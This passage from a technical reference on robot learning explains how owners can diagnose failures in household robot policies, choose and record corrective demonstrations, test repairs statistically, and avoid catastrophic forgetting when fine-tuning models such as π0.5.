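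GPT-4 can be confident in a wrong interpretation of what the user wants. A person who walks around a drill may be protecting electronics, or may not want to trip over something hard. Both explanations imply that the robot should avoid a laptop, but only the second implies that it should avoid a glass bottle. A demonstration with a bottle on the floor, or a short question to the user, would show which explanation is right.

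### On real robots

Both 2024 methods also ran on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. For LGA, the researchers recorded one demonstration for each of two tasks, bringing fruit and throwing away a drink. They then changed the scene, for example by replacing a soda can with a water bottle and adding unrelated objects. With PLGA, Spot learned from demonstrations with a drill and a shirt, then went round a laptop it had not seen in training. The researchers report that Spot completed the tasks consistently with both methods, but they give no success counts. Most of the failures came from the program that labels objects in the camera image. If the robot displayed its labels, an owner could spot a wrong one and correct it without recording another demonstration.

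Researchers had begun editing camera images to train robots before these tests. Peng and colleagues discuss two such projects from 2023, GenAug and ROSIE, which aim to train policies that cope with more varied scenes. They read the early results as a sign that visual changes alone can help a great deal on real robots. The designer usually specifies what to change in this work, so it doesn't show how to find out what a particular user considers irrelevant.

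In Xing and colleagues' 2025 test with swapped viewpoints, generated images of existing demonstrations raised a real robot arm's success rate by 35 percentage points. The researchers had created the problem themselves, so they knew which feature to edit, and their result corresponds to perfect feedback in the 2023 test. An owner who blamed the wrong feature would probably gain less.

Some wishes don't concern a visible feature of the scene. Changing the colour of the shorts in a recording, for example, would teach a robot nothing about folding them neatly. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) uses feedback along several dimensions to train a model of what people want, and then trains a policy that users can steer towards different preferences. Its four real-robot tasks include folding shorts and plating toast. Across these and two simulated tasks, the policies did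 significantly better than policies trained only on success or on a single choice between two runs. An owner who cares how neatly the robot folds shorts could use this kind of feedback.

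## Choosing which new demonstrations to collect

Every edited copy of a recording contains the same movement, so an owner whose robot needs to learn a different movement must record new demonstrations. A household robot can already handle most of the situations it meets in a day, and recording those again adds little. The owner can save a lot of time by recording only the situations where the robot fails, as long as the diagnosis is right.

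### How much a diagnosis saves

Suppose 5% of a household's requests involve a glass mug, and ten demonstrations with glass mugs would correct the failure. An owner who knows that glass is the problem needs to record only those ten. If the owner instead records requests as they come up, it will take an average of 10 / 0.05 = 200 recordings to get ten with glass mugs.

To see what happens when the diagnosis might be wrong, let q be the probability that it is right, f the share of requests that involve the failing condition, and n the number of demonstrations needed. The owner first records n demonstrations of the suspected condition. If the suspicion was wrong, assume that these don't help and that the owner goes back to recording whatever comes up. The expected total is

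n + (1 − q) × n / f.

The table shows this total for n = 10 and f = 5%.

| Chance that the diagnosis is right | Expected recordings | Saving compared with 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 20-fold |
| 90% | 30 | 6.7-fold |
| 70% | 70 | 2.9-fold |
| 50% | 110 | 1.8-fold |
| 20% | 170 | 1.2-fold |
| 5% | 200 | None |

Targeting saves recordings whenever q is greater than f, so even a poor guess is worth trying when the failing condition is rare. But a 10% chance that the guess is wrong cuts the 20-fold saving by two thirds.

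An owner can do better than this by recording for one suspected cause at a time and moving to the next if the first turns out to be wrong. If three causes are equally likely and one of them is the real one, this takes 20 recordings on average and 30 at most, but the owner has to fine-tune and test the robot after each batch. The owner can save even more work by ruling out suspected causes before recording anything, for example by putting a ceramic mug where the glass one stood.

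Besides the number of recordings, the owner can consider how much each correction would raise overall success. Correcting a failure that affects 5% of requests can raise it by at most 5 percentage points. If the robot also fails half the time on a cluttered counter, and 30% of requests involve clutter, correcting that could add up to 15 points. If both problems would take the same number of demonstrations to correct, the owner should start with the clutter, but it is hard to know in advance how many each would take.

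### Where extra demonstrations help most

The experiments in *Predictive Red Teaming* started with a grasping policy trained on more than 3,000 demonstrations, all recorded on the same pink surface with the same lighting. It succeeded about 65% of the time under those conditions. Its weaknesses were hard to guess: changing the table's height by a few centimetres reduced success to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made almost no difference.

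The researchers tested two policies on a real arm under twelve changed conditions, with at least 20 runs for each. They compared the results with predictions that their method, Roboart, had made from edited images. The predictions were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other, and they ranked the conditions fairly well.

The first policy was predicted to perform worst under blue light, with a blue table surface and at the changed table height. The researchers recorded about 100 demonstrations in each condition, taking about an hour for each. They then fine-tuned the policy on 80% old data and 20% new data. Its success rate in the three conditions rose to between two and seven times its earlier level. It also rose two- to fivefold with other colours of light and table surface, for which they had recorded no new demonstrations.

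The researchers compared the fine-tuned policy only with the policy before fine-tuning. They did not try fine-tuning on 300 new demonstrations spread over all twelve conditions, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from choosing the right three. The improvement with other colours is also less surprising than it sounds, since two of the three chosen conditions were changes of colour.

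Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, made the missing comparison. Their method estimates how much a policy would gain from more demonstrations that vary a given factor, such as the lighting or the table's height. They train several policies on the existing data, each with a different number of the demonstrations that vary this factor, and test them all in scenes unlike the training scenes. They then fit a curve to the success rates:

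Φ(n) = 1 − a(n + m)^b, with a > 0 and b < 0.

Here Φ(n) is the predicted success rate with n demonstrations that vary the factor, m is the number of other demonstrations, and the fit determines a and b. Because b is negative, each extra demonstration helps less than the one before. Extending the curve by K demonstrations predicts what those K would add. To train fewer policies, the researchers usually drew one curve for each pair of factors. They then spent the whole budget on the pair with the largest predicted gain.

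They compared this with three other ways of dividing the same budget. One gave every factor an equal share, one gave the whole budget to the factor with the lowest success rate, and one used Re-Mix, an existing method for weighting training data. The table gives average success rates in per cent across five simulated tasks.

| How the budget was spent | 20 new demonstrations | 100 new demonstrations |
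|---|---|---|
| On the largest predicted gain | 54.9 | 66.9 |
| On the factor with the lowest success | 50.8 | 58.5 |
| In equal shares | 48.1 | 55.4 |
| By Re-Mix's weights | 45.0 | 47.2 |

On average, 20 demonstrations chosen by the curves did about as well as 100 split equally, but the advantage varied a great deal between tasks. In a pick-and-place task, 100 demonstrations chosen by the curves gave a success rate of 64.4%, and an equal split gave 64.3%. In one version of a task where the robot pulls a cube with a tool, the curves gave 83.5% and the lowest-success rule gave 83.1%, although the paper's text claims an advantage of around 10% over every alternative there.

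More demonstrations did not always help. In the same cube task, when the budget rose from 20 to 100 demonstrations, success fell from 62.7% to 56.6% with equal shares and from 61.9% to 28.7% with Re-Mix. Some of the drop could be chance variation between training runs, but it is still a reason to test a policy after each batch.

When no factor stood out, spreading the new demonstrations worked better than concentrating them. In the pick-and-place task, where the curves were similar, spreading 100 demonstrations over all the pairs in proportion to their predicted gains gave 70.2%, compared with 62.0% for concentrating them (elsewhere the paper gives 64.4% for concentrating). In a real task of putting a computer mouse in a drawer, one pair clearly stood out, and concentrating 20 demonstrations on it gave 58.3%, compared with 31.3% for spreading them.

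Owners would naturally collect more demonstrations of whatever the robot does worst. This did better on average than dividing the demonstrations equally, but it can waste effort on a problem that demonstrations can't solve, such as a glass cup that the robot's sensor barely detects. The curves measure how quickly success improves as demonstrations are added, so an owner who used them would give such a problem low priority.

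On a real robot arm, Zha and colleagues' method beat the best alternative by up to 26 percentage points, including in tasks where they fine-tuned π0. They tested each policy in about 15 runs, so one run changes the success rate by about 7 points, and the exact size of the advantage is uncertain.

Drawing the curves also takes a lot of training and testing. With five factors, the paired version required 12 trained policies. At 15 real runs each, that would be 180 test runs to decide where to record 20 or 100 demonstrations, which might be practical for a manufacturer but not for an owner. Another version still trains the policies but doesn't run them on the robot. It uses each policy to measure how similar the first camera images from the new conditions are to that policy's training images. In five of six simulated comparisons, this version beat all three alternatives. Equal shares won the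 sixth, with 78.5% against 73.4%.

### Why the robot's own mistakes are worth recording

An owner also has to decide which moments to record. A person who demonstrates a task well rarely makes a bad grasp, so the demonstrations rarely show what to do after one. The robot does make bad grasps, and it may then reach states that no demonstration covers.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how much this can cost. Consider a task of T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let J(π) be the policy's expected total cost and J(π*) the demonstrator's. If the policy would choose a different action from the demonstrator with probability ε in the states that the demonstrator visits, then

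J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the extra cost can be as high as 100, meaning that every step goes wrong. To see how a 1% error rate can affect many steps, suppose a robot has a 1% chance of slipping at each step and can never recover. It has a 63% chance of slipping at least once in 100 steps, and on average 37 of the 100 steps go wrong. If it always recovered immediately, only one step would go wrong on average.

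Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The policy runs, the demonstrator states the right action for each state that the policy reaches, and the policy trains on all the data collected so far. This cycle then repeats. If a policy has an error rate of ε in the states that it reaches itself, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε,

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. If u is 1, the extra cost in the example is at most 1. If it takes the demonstrator about five costly steps to put things right, u is about 5 and so is the limit. But if the robot has dropped a glass mug, nobody can recover, u can be as high as 100, and the limit is no better than before.

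Both formulas are upper bounds, so they don't predict that corrections will make a robot 100 times better. The two error rates also refer to different states. A policy that matches a person's actions 99% of the time in states from clean demonstrations may match them much less often in states it reaches through its own mistakes.

Later work has narrowed the theoretical advantage of corrections. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed behaviour cloning with the logarithmic formula given near the start of this reference. They assumed that the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state, and that the policy uses the same rule at every step. Under these assumptions, the guarantee from ordinary demonstrations also grows only in proportion to T, and corrections can't improve on it in general. In their experiments on a simulated walking task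 and an Atari game, the gap between policy and demonstrator didn't widen as runs got longer.

However, this analysis also assumes that some setting of the policy's parameters would reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour exactly. That assumption may be false when the person can see a glass mug clearly but the robot's camera can't. Foster and colleagues expect corrections to have practical benefits that the usual theoretical assumptions are too coarse to explain. Finding out how much corrections help a particular robot therefore requires experiments.

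### Taking over when the robot goes wrong

DAgger is awkward for people to use. In its simplest form, a person has to give the right steering angle while the policy drives, without feeling the effect of their answer. In another form, control switches at random between the person and the policy. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) instead lets the person decide when to take over. The person drives until the situation is safe and then hands control back. Only the actions recorded while the person is in control become training data.

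They tested this on a car that had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. The policy first learned from 10,000 recorded actions, then from about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. Each action is one steering and speed command at one moment, so there were far fewer takeovers than actions. Two other policies got the same amount of data, one from DAgger and one from ordinary demonstrations. In simulation, the policy trained on takeovers learned faster and more steadily than both.

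The researchers then trained and tested policies on a real car with simulated obstacles. The policy trained on ordinary demonstrations left the road six times and collided once. The DAgger policy left the road once and collided once, and the policy trained on takeovers did neither. Kelly and colleagues warn that the test was too small for firm conclusions.

Takeovers also helped show where the policy was still weak. The policy was a group of neural networks trained on the same data, and the researchers measured how much the networks disagreed each time the person took over. They averaged the last quarter of these measurements to get a threshold. The simulated car had 12 times as many collisions per metre when they started it in situations where disagreement was above the threshold as when they started it below. A manufacturer could use such a threshold to decide which situations to record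 demonstrations in next.

*RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has the person who takes over first move the robot back to a familiar position, then complete the step that was going wrong. The run ends there, and the next one starts from the beginning. Moving back is often easier to learn than the step itself, and it lets the robot try again, although it undoes some progress and would look like a mistake in an ordinary demonstration. If a robot gets a hanger into a collar half the time and can always return to try again, it will succeed within three attempts 87.5% of the time.

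Ordinary demonstrations contain few recoveries. In a sample from DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations, Hu and colleagues found a recovery in only 3.68% of the recordings. To help people choose where to return to, they put a heatmap over the camera image, showing where the robot's grippers had spent the most time in the first demonstrations.

One group trained a two-armed robot to hang up a shirt, seal an airtight container and pack a takeaway box. With about 5 hours of data, including the initial demonstrations, the robot completed the whole shirt task in 78.3% of 60 trials. Another group had needed about 89 hours to reach 75.0% on a similar task, and a third had reached about 63.6% with 116 hours.

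These groups used different robots and policies, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the corrections. Hu and colleagues also compared their method with ordinary demonstrations on their own robot, but only for the shirt task. They report at least a twofold saving in data on that task, a safer figure than the tenfold saving in the paper's summary. Their method also did better than takeovers without the step back.

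The 5 hours don't include runs in which the robot succeeded without help, because the person spent no time recording them. Someone still had to watch in case the robot went wrong. An owner who plans for 5 hours would also need time to watch these runs and to retrain the robot after each of about six rounds.

### When a few corrections repair only one scene

An owner is more likely to give a robot a few corrections than hours of them. When Bahety and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on a handful of takeovers, the reported 40% gain in success occurred only in the scenes where the takeovers had happened.

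The training method may have contributed to this. Bahety and colleagues trained for 20,000 iterations, and they mention only the corrections as training data. That many passes over so few examples could easily lead a policy to memorise them. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, four fifths of each training batch was old data, and Hu and colleagues kept all their earlier recordings in the training set. An owner who can choose should also keep the old data in training, which may also help preserve the robot's existing skills.

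Very few new examples can also have too little effect when there are many old ones, as in Fang and colleagues' test with three identical cups. More recordings of the neglected cups would probably have helped, but what the recordings show also matters.

The best new recordings are often those in which the wanted behaviour and the robot's shortcut require different actions. The clearest evidence comes from CoinRun, where agents had learned to run to the end of the level instead of collecting the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained new agents, varying how often the coin appeared at a random place. Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced how often agents ran past it in the test levels, and moving it in more levels reduced this further.

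These agents learned from scratch on the mixed levels, so the result doesn't show that a small batch of new levels would correct an agent that had already learned to run to the right. Also, 2% of 3,000 demonstrations is 60, which is more than most owners would want to record. Robots that learn from demonstrations may need a different share than game agents that learn from rewards.

The maze experiments show that demonstrations have to vary widely enough to break the link between the goal and its usual place. Agents did better as the region where the cheese could appear grew, but they kept using the corner as a guide until that region was quite large. If the owner records the glass mug in ten spots, all on the left of the counter, "go left" still fits every recording.

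For the glass mug, the owner could spread ten recordings across the whole counter and, in some of them, put a ceramic mug or another object where the glass one used to be. The customer who considers the glass object a cup instead needs recordings in which the glass cup and a mug are both on the counter and the robot takes the mug. In both homes, a few recordings should start from a position where the robot failed, for example with the gripper closed beside the handle, and show how to back away and try again.

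### Helping people who have never taught a robot

Most owners won't know which demonstrations would teach a robot the most. In *How Can Everyday Users Efficiently Teach Robots by Demonstrations?*, Sakr, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use a measure of the robot's uncertainty to guide people towards more useful ones. They reason that a demonstration adds more where the robot's uncertainty about what to do is higher.

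Suppose an owner has recorded three demonstrations on the left of the counter. A program trains several copies of the policy on them and compares the paths that the copies predict for mugs in other places. On the left, the paths stay within 1 cm of one another. On the far right, they are up to 9 cm apart. The program would then ask for the next demonstration on the far right, even if the owner had been about to record a fourth one on the left. (These numbers are invented, and there are other ways to measure uncertainty.)

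This kind of guidance finds gaps in the data, but it can miss a shortcut the agent has learned. An agent that always runs right in CoinRun may show little uncertainty when the coin is somewhere else. If all the copies of a policy learned the same wrong rule, their outputs will agree, and the program won't prompt the owner for the demonstration that would expose the mistake. The owner still has to point out failures that occur when the robot's confidence is high.

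People can also learn to teach better. *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (2024) covers dynamic skills, where the size of each action matters as well as its direction. At first, people tended to push hard towards the target, with or without guidance. Most people without guidance went on to vary only the direction of their actions. Those with guidance began to vary the size too, and their teaching improved in the later phases. The improvement lasted and carried over to other skills.

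*Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) reports a similar result for robots that combine demonstrations with learning from rewards. Guidance significantly improved the quality of people's demonstrations, including in new tasks they had not been trained on. Robots benefited most in long tasks. A short lesson when a household robot arrives could therefore keep helping its owner as they teach it new chores. However, the tasks were simpler than most housework, and both papers leave harder ones to future work.

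An owner may need help with both what to demonstrate and how to demonstrate it. A program can suggest recording at the far side of the counter, but a clumsy recording there can still teach the robot a clumsy movement. Practice with feedback helps the owner perform the demonstration well.

### Learning from one user's own examples

Users can also teach a language model their writing style with demonstrations, such as a few of their own emails. *Show, Don't Tell* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduced DITTO, an early method for this that fine-tunes a model on fewer than ten examples from one user. The model attempts the same tasks, and DITTO trains it to prefer the user's version to each attempt. As the model improves, it produces new attempts for comparison.

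As in DAgger, the training covers what the model itself tends to produce as well as the user's finished text. This method needs less work from the user, though, because it reuses the original examples for every comparison. Like a small set of robot demonstrations, those examples may cover too few situations. If they are all thank-you notes, the model has little evidence about how the same person turns down an invitation.

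Later systems, such as the agents in Wang, Gandhi and colleagues' 2026 study, collect more of their examples during ordinary use. Those agents learned wording more easily than framing, so it may help to choose examples that differ in framing. Ten emails to the same colleague show a lot about someone's wording, but two emails about the same delay, one to a colleague and one to a customer, also show what the writer changes for each reader.

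## Checking that the repair works and has broken nothing

Suppose the owner has fine-tuned the robot on ten new demonstrations and then sees it pick up the glass mug. One success could be luck, and it doesn't show whether the robot can lift the mug from another shelf or still fetch a ceramic one.

### Failures recovered and successes broken

A repair can change runs that used to succeed as well as runs that used to fail. Kwon and colleagues write the gain from a correction as

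Δ = p ρ − (1 − p) β.

Here p is the share of runs that fail without the correction, ρ is the chance that the correction turns such a failure into a success, and β is the chance that it turns a success into a failure. The formula was written for one-sentence corrections, but it applies to any repair.

Most of their simulated tests retried only the failed runs, which leaves β unknown. The exception was a task in which π0.5 had to put a mug in a microwave and close the door. Alone, it succeeded in 41 of 50 runs. When the researchers replayed the correction on all 50, it recovered 5 of the 9 failures but lost 8 of the 41 successes. The gain was therefore

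Δ = (9/50 × 5/9) − (41/50 × 8/41) = 0.10 − 0.16 = −0.06,

and the total fell from 41 to 38. Counting only the recovered failures would have given 46 out of 50.

These numbers don't prove that the correction did harm. π0.5's movements are partly random, so some outcomes would have changed on a rerun even without the correction. If every run had the same 18% chance of failing, running all 50 again would on average turn 7.4 failures into successes and 7.4 successes into failures. The correction may have done nothing. The experiment did not include a second set of runs without the correction, which would have helped to settle this.

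The formula also shows why a good policy is easy to make worse. If a policy fails in half of its runs, a correction that fixes every failure helps unless it also breaks every success. If the policy fails in only 5% of its runs, the same correction lowers the overall success rate if it breaks more than 5.3% of the successes.

One safeguard is to apply a correction only where it is likely to help. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* tries to do this with a system that rewords instructions. On a real robot arm, the system at first reworded the instruction in 61.1% of the cases where rewording made success less likely. A stricter threshold, set using separate cases in which rewording had done harm, reduced this rate to 2.2%. The system still reworded the instruction in nearly all the cases where rewording helped. The guarantee behind the threshold holds only in conditions like those used to set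 it.

### What ten trials can show

If a robot's true success rate is r, it has a probability of r¹⁰ of succeeding ten times in a row. The usual 95% lower bound is the value of r that makes this probability 2.5%, which is 0.025^(1/10), or about 69%. Ten successes in ten trials are therefore compatible with a robot that fails almost a third of the time. Twenty out of twenty raises the bound to 83%, and thirty out of thirty raises it to 88%. After eight successes in ten trials, the true rate could be anywhere from 44 to 97%. (This is the Clopper–Pearson method. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) describes it as common but looser than necessary.)

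Comparing two versions of a policy takes many more trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 80% to 90%, a tester needs about 200 trials of each version. For a rise from 60% to 70%, *Physical AI* gives 356 trials of each. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), one policy succeeds in 15 of 18 trials and another in 11 of 17, but the second still has an 11% probability of being better.

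All these calculations treat the trials as independent. Ten attempts in one afternoon with the mug in one spot share the same light and distance, so they show little about how the robot will do in the evening.

Owners can learn more from ten trials by pairing them. Before the repair, the owner marks ten spots for the mug and runs the robot once for each. After the repair, the owner repeats all ten and looks only at the spots where the result changed. If the repair did nothing, each change would be equally likely to be for better or worse. Six changes for the better and none for the worse would therefore be fairly convincing, since six changes would all go the same way by chance only about 3% of the time.

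This works only for a large improvement, such as when a robot that always dropped the glass mug now usually lifts it. A difference of 20 percentage points requires 57 pairs, according to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026).

The owner should also choose the number of trials in advance. A robot that succeeds half the time has a 51% chance of producing three successes in a row within ten attempts, so anyone who stops at a good streak will often approve a bad repair. Researchers can stop early if they use a statistical test designed for it, such as the one in *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which checks after each trial whether the evidence is sufficient.

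### Which trials to run

An owner who uses all ten trials on the repaired chore learns nothing about the others. Spreading the trials across chores is a better way to catch a bad repair. The table shows one way to do this for an owner who wants the robot to fetch any mug.

| Kind of trial | Runs | Example | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case that failed | 2 | The glass mug in its original spot | The repair did not work |
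| Near variants | 3 | The glass mug in a new spot, under a different lamp, or with a ceramic mug where it used to be | The repair works only in the scene from the demonstrations |
| Cases where the feature should matter | 2 | "Get the metal mug", with the glass one beside it | The robot now ignores material even when the request mentions it |
| Old tasks | 3 | Three different chores that the robot used to do reliably | Fine-tuning has damaged an earlier skill |

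The customer who considers the glass object a cup would replace the third row with a scene that has both the cup and a mug on the table, and check that the robot takes the mug.

A few runs can reveal serious damage but will usually miss slight damage. If an old chore now fails 80% of the time, a single run has an 80% chance of showing it. If it fails 10% of the time, even three runs have only a 27% chance. When a run fails, the owner should repeat the chore a few times before blaming the repair, because the robot may have failed at it occasionally before the repair too. This is easier to judge if the owner tested the old chores before fine-tuning.

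### Repairs that pass for the wrong reason

A robot can pass a test on the repaired task by doing that task regardless of what it is asked to do. Garg, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation*, ran the π0.5 model on a two-armed robot whose hardware differed slightly from that of the robots in its training data. In trials with unfamiliar objects, the robot reached for the requested object 70% of the time but never grasped one. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on 30 demonstrations of picking up a green cube, the robot could grasp a cube in half of its trials. But in trials with unfamiliar objects, it reached for the requested one only 40% of the time.

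The policy could reproduce the original demonstrations without using the instruction. When the researchers recorded 15 demonstrations with a red cube and 15 with a green one, and put both cubes in every scene, the policy followed instructions better. On requests to pick up an object and place it elsewhere, it reached for the right one in 75% of trials, compared with 45% after training on the green cube alone. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

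A policy can also pass a test by memorising the scene. The policy that Bahety and colleagues fine-tuned would have looked repaired if they had tested it only in the scenes where a person had corrected it, without moving objects or trying new scenes.

An owner can check whether the robot has memorised positions by leaving two or three spots on the counter out of the demonstrations and testing it there. The most revealing check is to move the glass mug, put a ceramic one in its old spot, and ask for the glass mug by name. If the arm goes to the old spot, the robot has probably memorised the position. If it goes to the glass mug but fumbles the grasp, it has found the right object and needs more practice with the movement. The owner can also take the mug away and see whether the hand still closes on the empty spot, or ask for a plate and see whether the robot brings the mug.

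### How fine-tuning erases earlier skills

A policy uses many of the same parameters for different tasks. Fine-tuning adjusts them to reduce errors on the new demonstrations without accounting for errors on the old tasks, so it can make the policy worse at those tasks. Researchers call a severe loss of earlier skills catastrophic forgetting.

Garg and colleagues measured it in simulation. They trained π0.5 on ten tasks and then fine-tuned it on two new block-stacking tasks. The table gives average success rates in per cent, with 50 runs per task.

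| What the policy trained on in the second stage | Ten old tasks | Two new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 90.8 | – |
| New demonstrations only | 16.6 | 93.0 |
| New demonstrations only, changing few parameters | 28.0 | 87.0 |
| New demonstrations and ten of its own runs per old task | 70.6 | 98.0 |
| New demonstrations and the stored old ones | 85.6 | 97.0 |
| New and stored old demonstrations, changing few parameters | 84.6 | 77.0 |

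With new demonstrations only, six of the ten old tasks fell to zero, while one stayed at 60%. The damage is uneven, so an owner should try several different chores once each instead of one chore several times.

Real robots also forget earlier tasks when they are trained on new ones. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 on five single-arm tasks, one after another. After the last task, its average score was 31.4 out of 100, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. Its score had dropped to 20 on the first task and to 0 on the second. When the researchers mixed in demonstrations from earlier tasks, the average was 97.2.

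Fine-tuning only on corrections can even worsen performance on the tasks they were meant to improve. In *RECALL*, Karli and Fitzgerald (2026) started with a policy that succeeded in 59.8% of runs across ten simulated tasks. For the five weakest tasks, they recorded demonstrations from moments when a program predicted that the policy needed help. The next table gives success rates in per cent.

| Training data | Five corrected tasks | Five other tasks |
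|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.0 | 87.6 |
| Corrections only | 0.4 | 56.4 |
| Corrections only, with much smaller updates | 34.4 | 91.2 |
| Corrections and old data for the corrected tasks | 42.8 | 83.6 |
| Corrections and all the old data | 49.2 | 95.6 |

The corrections began partway through a task, so a policy trained only on them had few examples of how to start a task. That probably explains much of the drop from 32.0% to 0.4%.

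### Keeping the earlier skills

Mixing in old data worked best in all three studies, and a small amount may be enough. Zhu and colleagues found that storing 2% of the recorded runs prevented any average loss on earlier tasks, while storing 0.2% led to a loss of about 9 points. Training also has to use the stored runs often enough. When only 5% of training batches came from old data, performance on earlier tasks fell by 21 points.

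The stored data has to cover every skill worth keeping. When Karli and Fitzgerald mixed in stored data only for the corrected tasks, the other five tasks did worse than before. Stored data can also make the policy worse at the new skills. When Garg and colleagues tested those skills on unfamiliar objects, the policy trained only on new demonstrations succeeded in 57.0% of runs, and the one that also trained on stored data succeeded in 30.0%.

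Owners rarely have the manufacturer's training data, so Garg and colleagues instead record the unmodified policy attempting familiar chores on the owner's robot, then mix those recordings with the new demonstrations. Many of the attempts fail, but they still show the policy responding to different instructions. On the real robot, the policy completed 55% of pick-and-place trials after this training, compared with none after training on the pick-up demonstrations alone. The recordings need some checking because poor ones made the results worse.

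Changing less of the policy is a weaker remedy for forgetting. Garg and colleagues tested low-rank adaptation ("changing few parameters" in the table of their results), which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small add-on. Without old data, the policy still lost most of its old skills. Karli and Fitzgerald's smaller updates preserved the old tasks, but mainly because the policy learned so little that the corrected tasks barely improved. Penalising changes to parameters that matter for old tasks had a similar result.

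*Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (Yadav, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead averages the parameters of the original and fine-tuned policies. It reports that the merged policy keeps its general abilities and handles variations of the new task better than either policy alone.

A correction can't erase what a frozen policy has learned, and removing the correction brings back the old behaviour. While active, the correction can still break runs that would have succeeded, so a frozen policy needs the same tests. The advantage of freezing the policy may be greatest in unfamiliar scenes. In *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, fine-tuning the policy on its own successful runs helped in scenes like those it had trained on but reduced success in others, while rewording the instructions helped in both.

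Fine-tuning usually produces several saved versions of a policy, and someone has to choose one. At a 2026 robotics competition described in *How to Better Train VLAs* (2026), one team fine-tuned its policy on a small set of recordings made on site, then chose among the saved versions using recordings it had kept out of training. An owner who chooses by trial runs should test the chosen version again in new trials, because the best score tends to overstate the true success rate. If five versions all have a true success rate of 70% and each gets ten trials, the best score will average 8.6 out of 10.

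The owner should also keep a copy of the policy from before the repair. If the repaired policy fails at an old chore and no copy exists, a handful of demonstrations of that chore may be enough to recover the skill. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that a few steps of fine-tuning on an apparently forgotten task can restore it.
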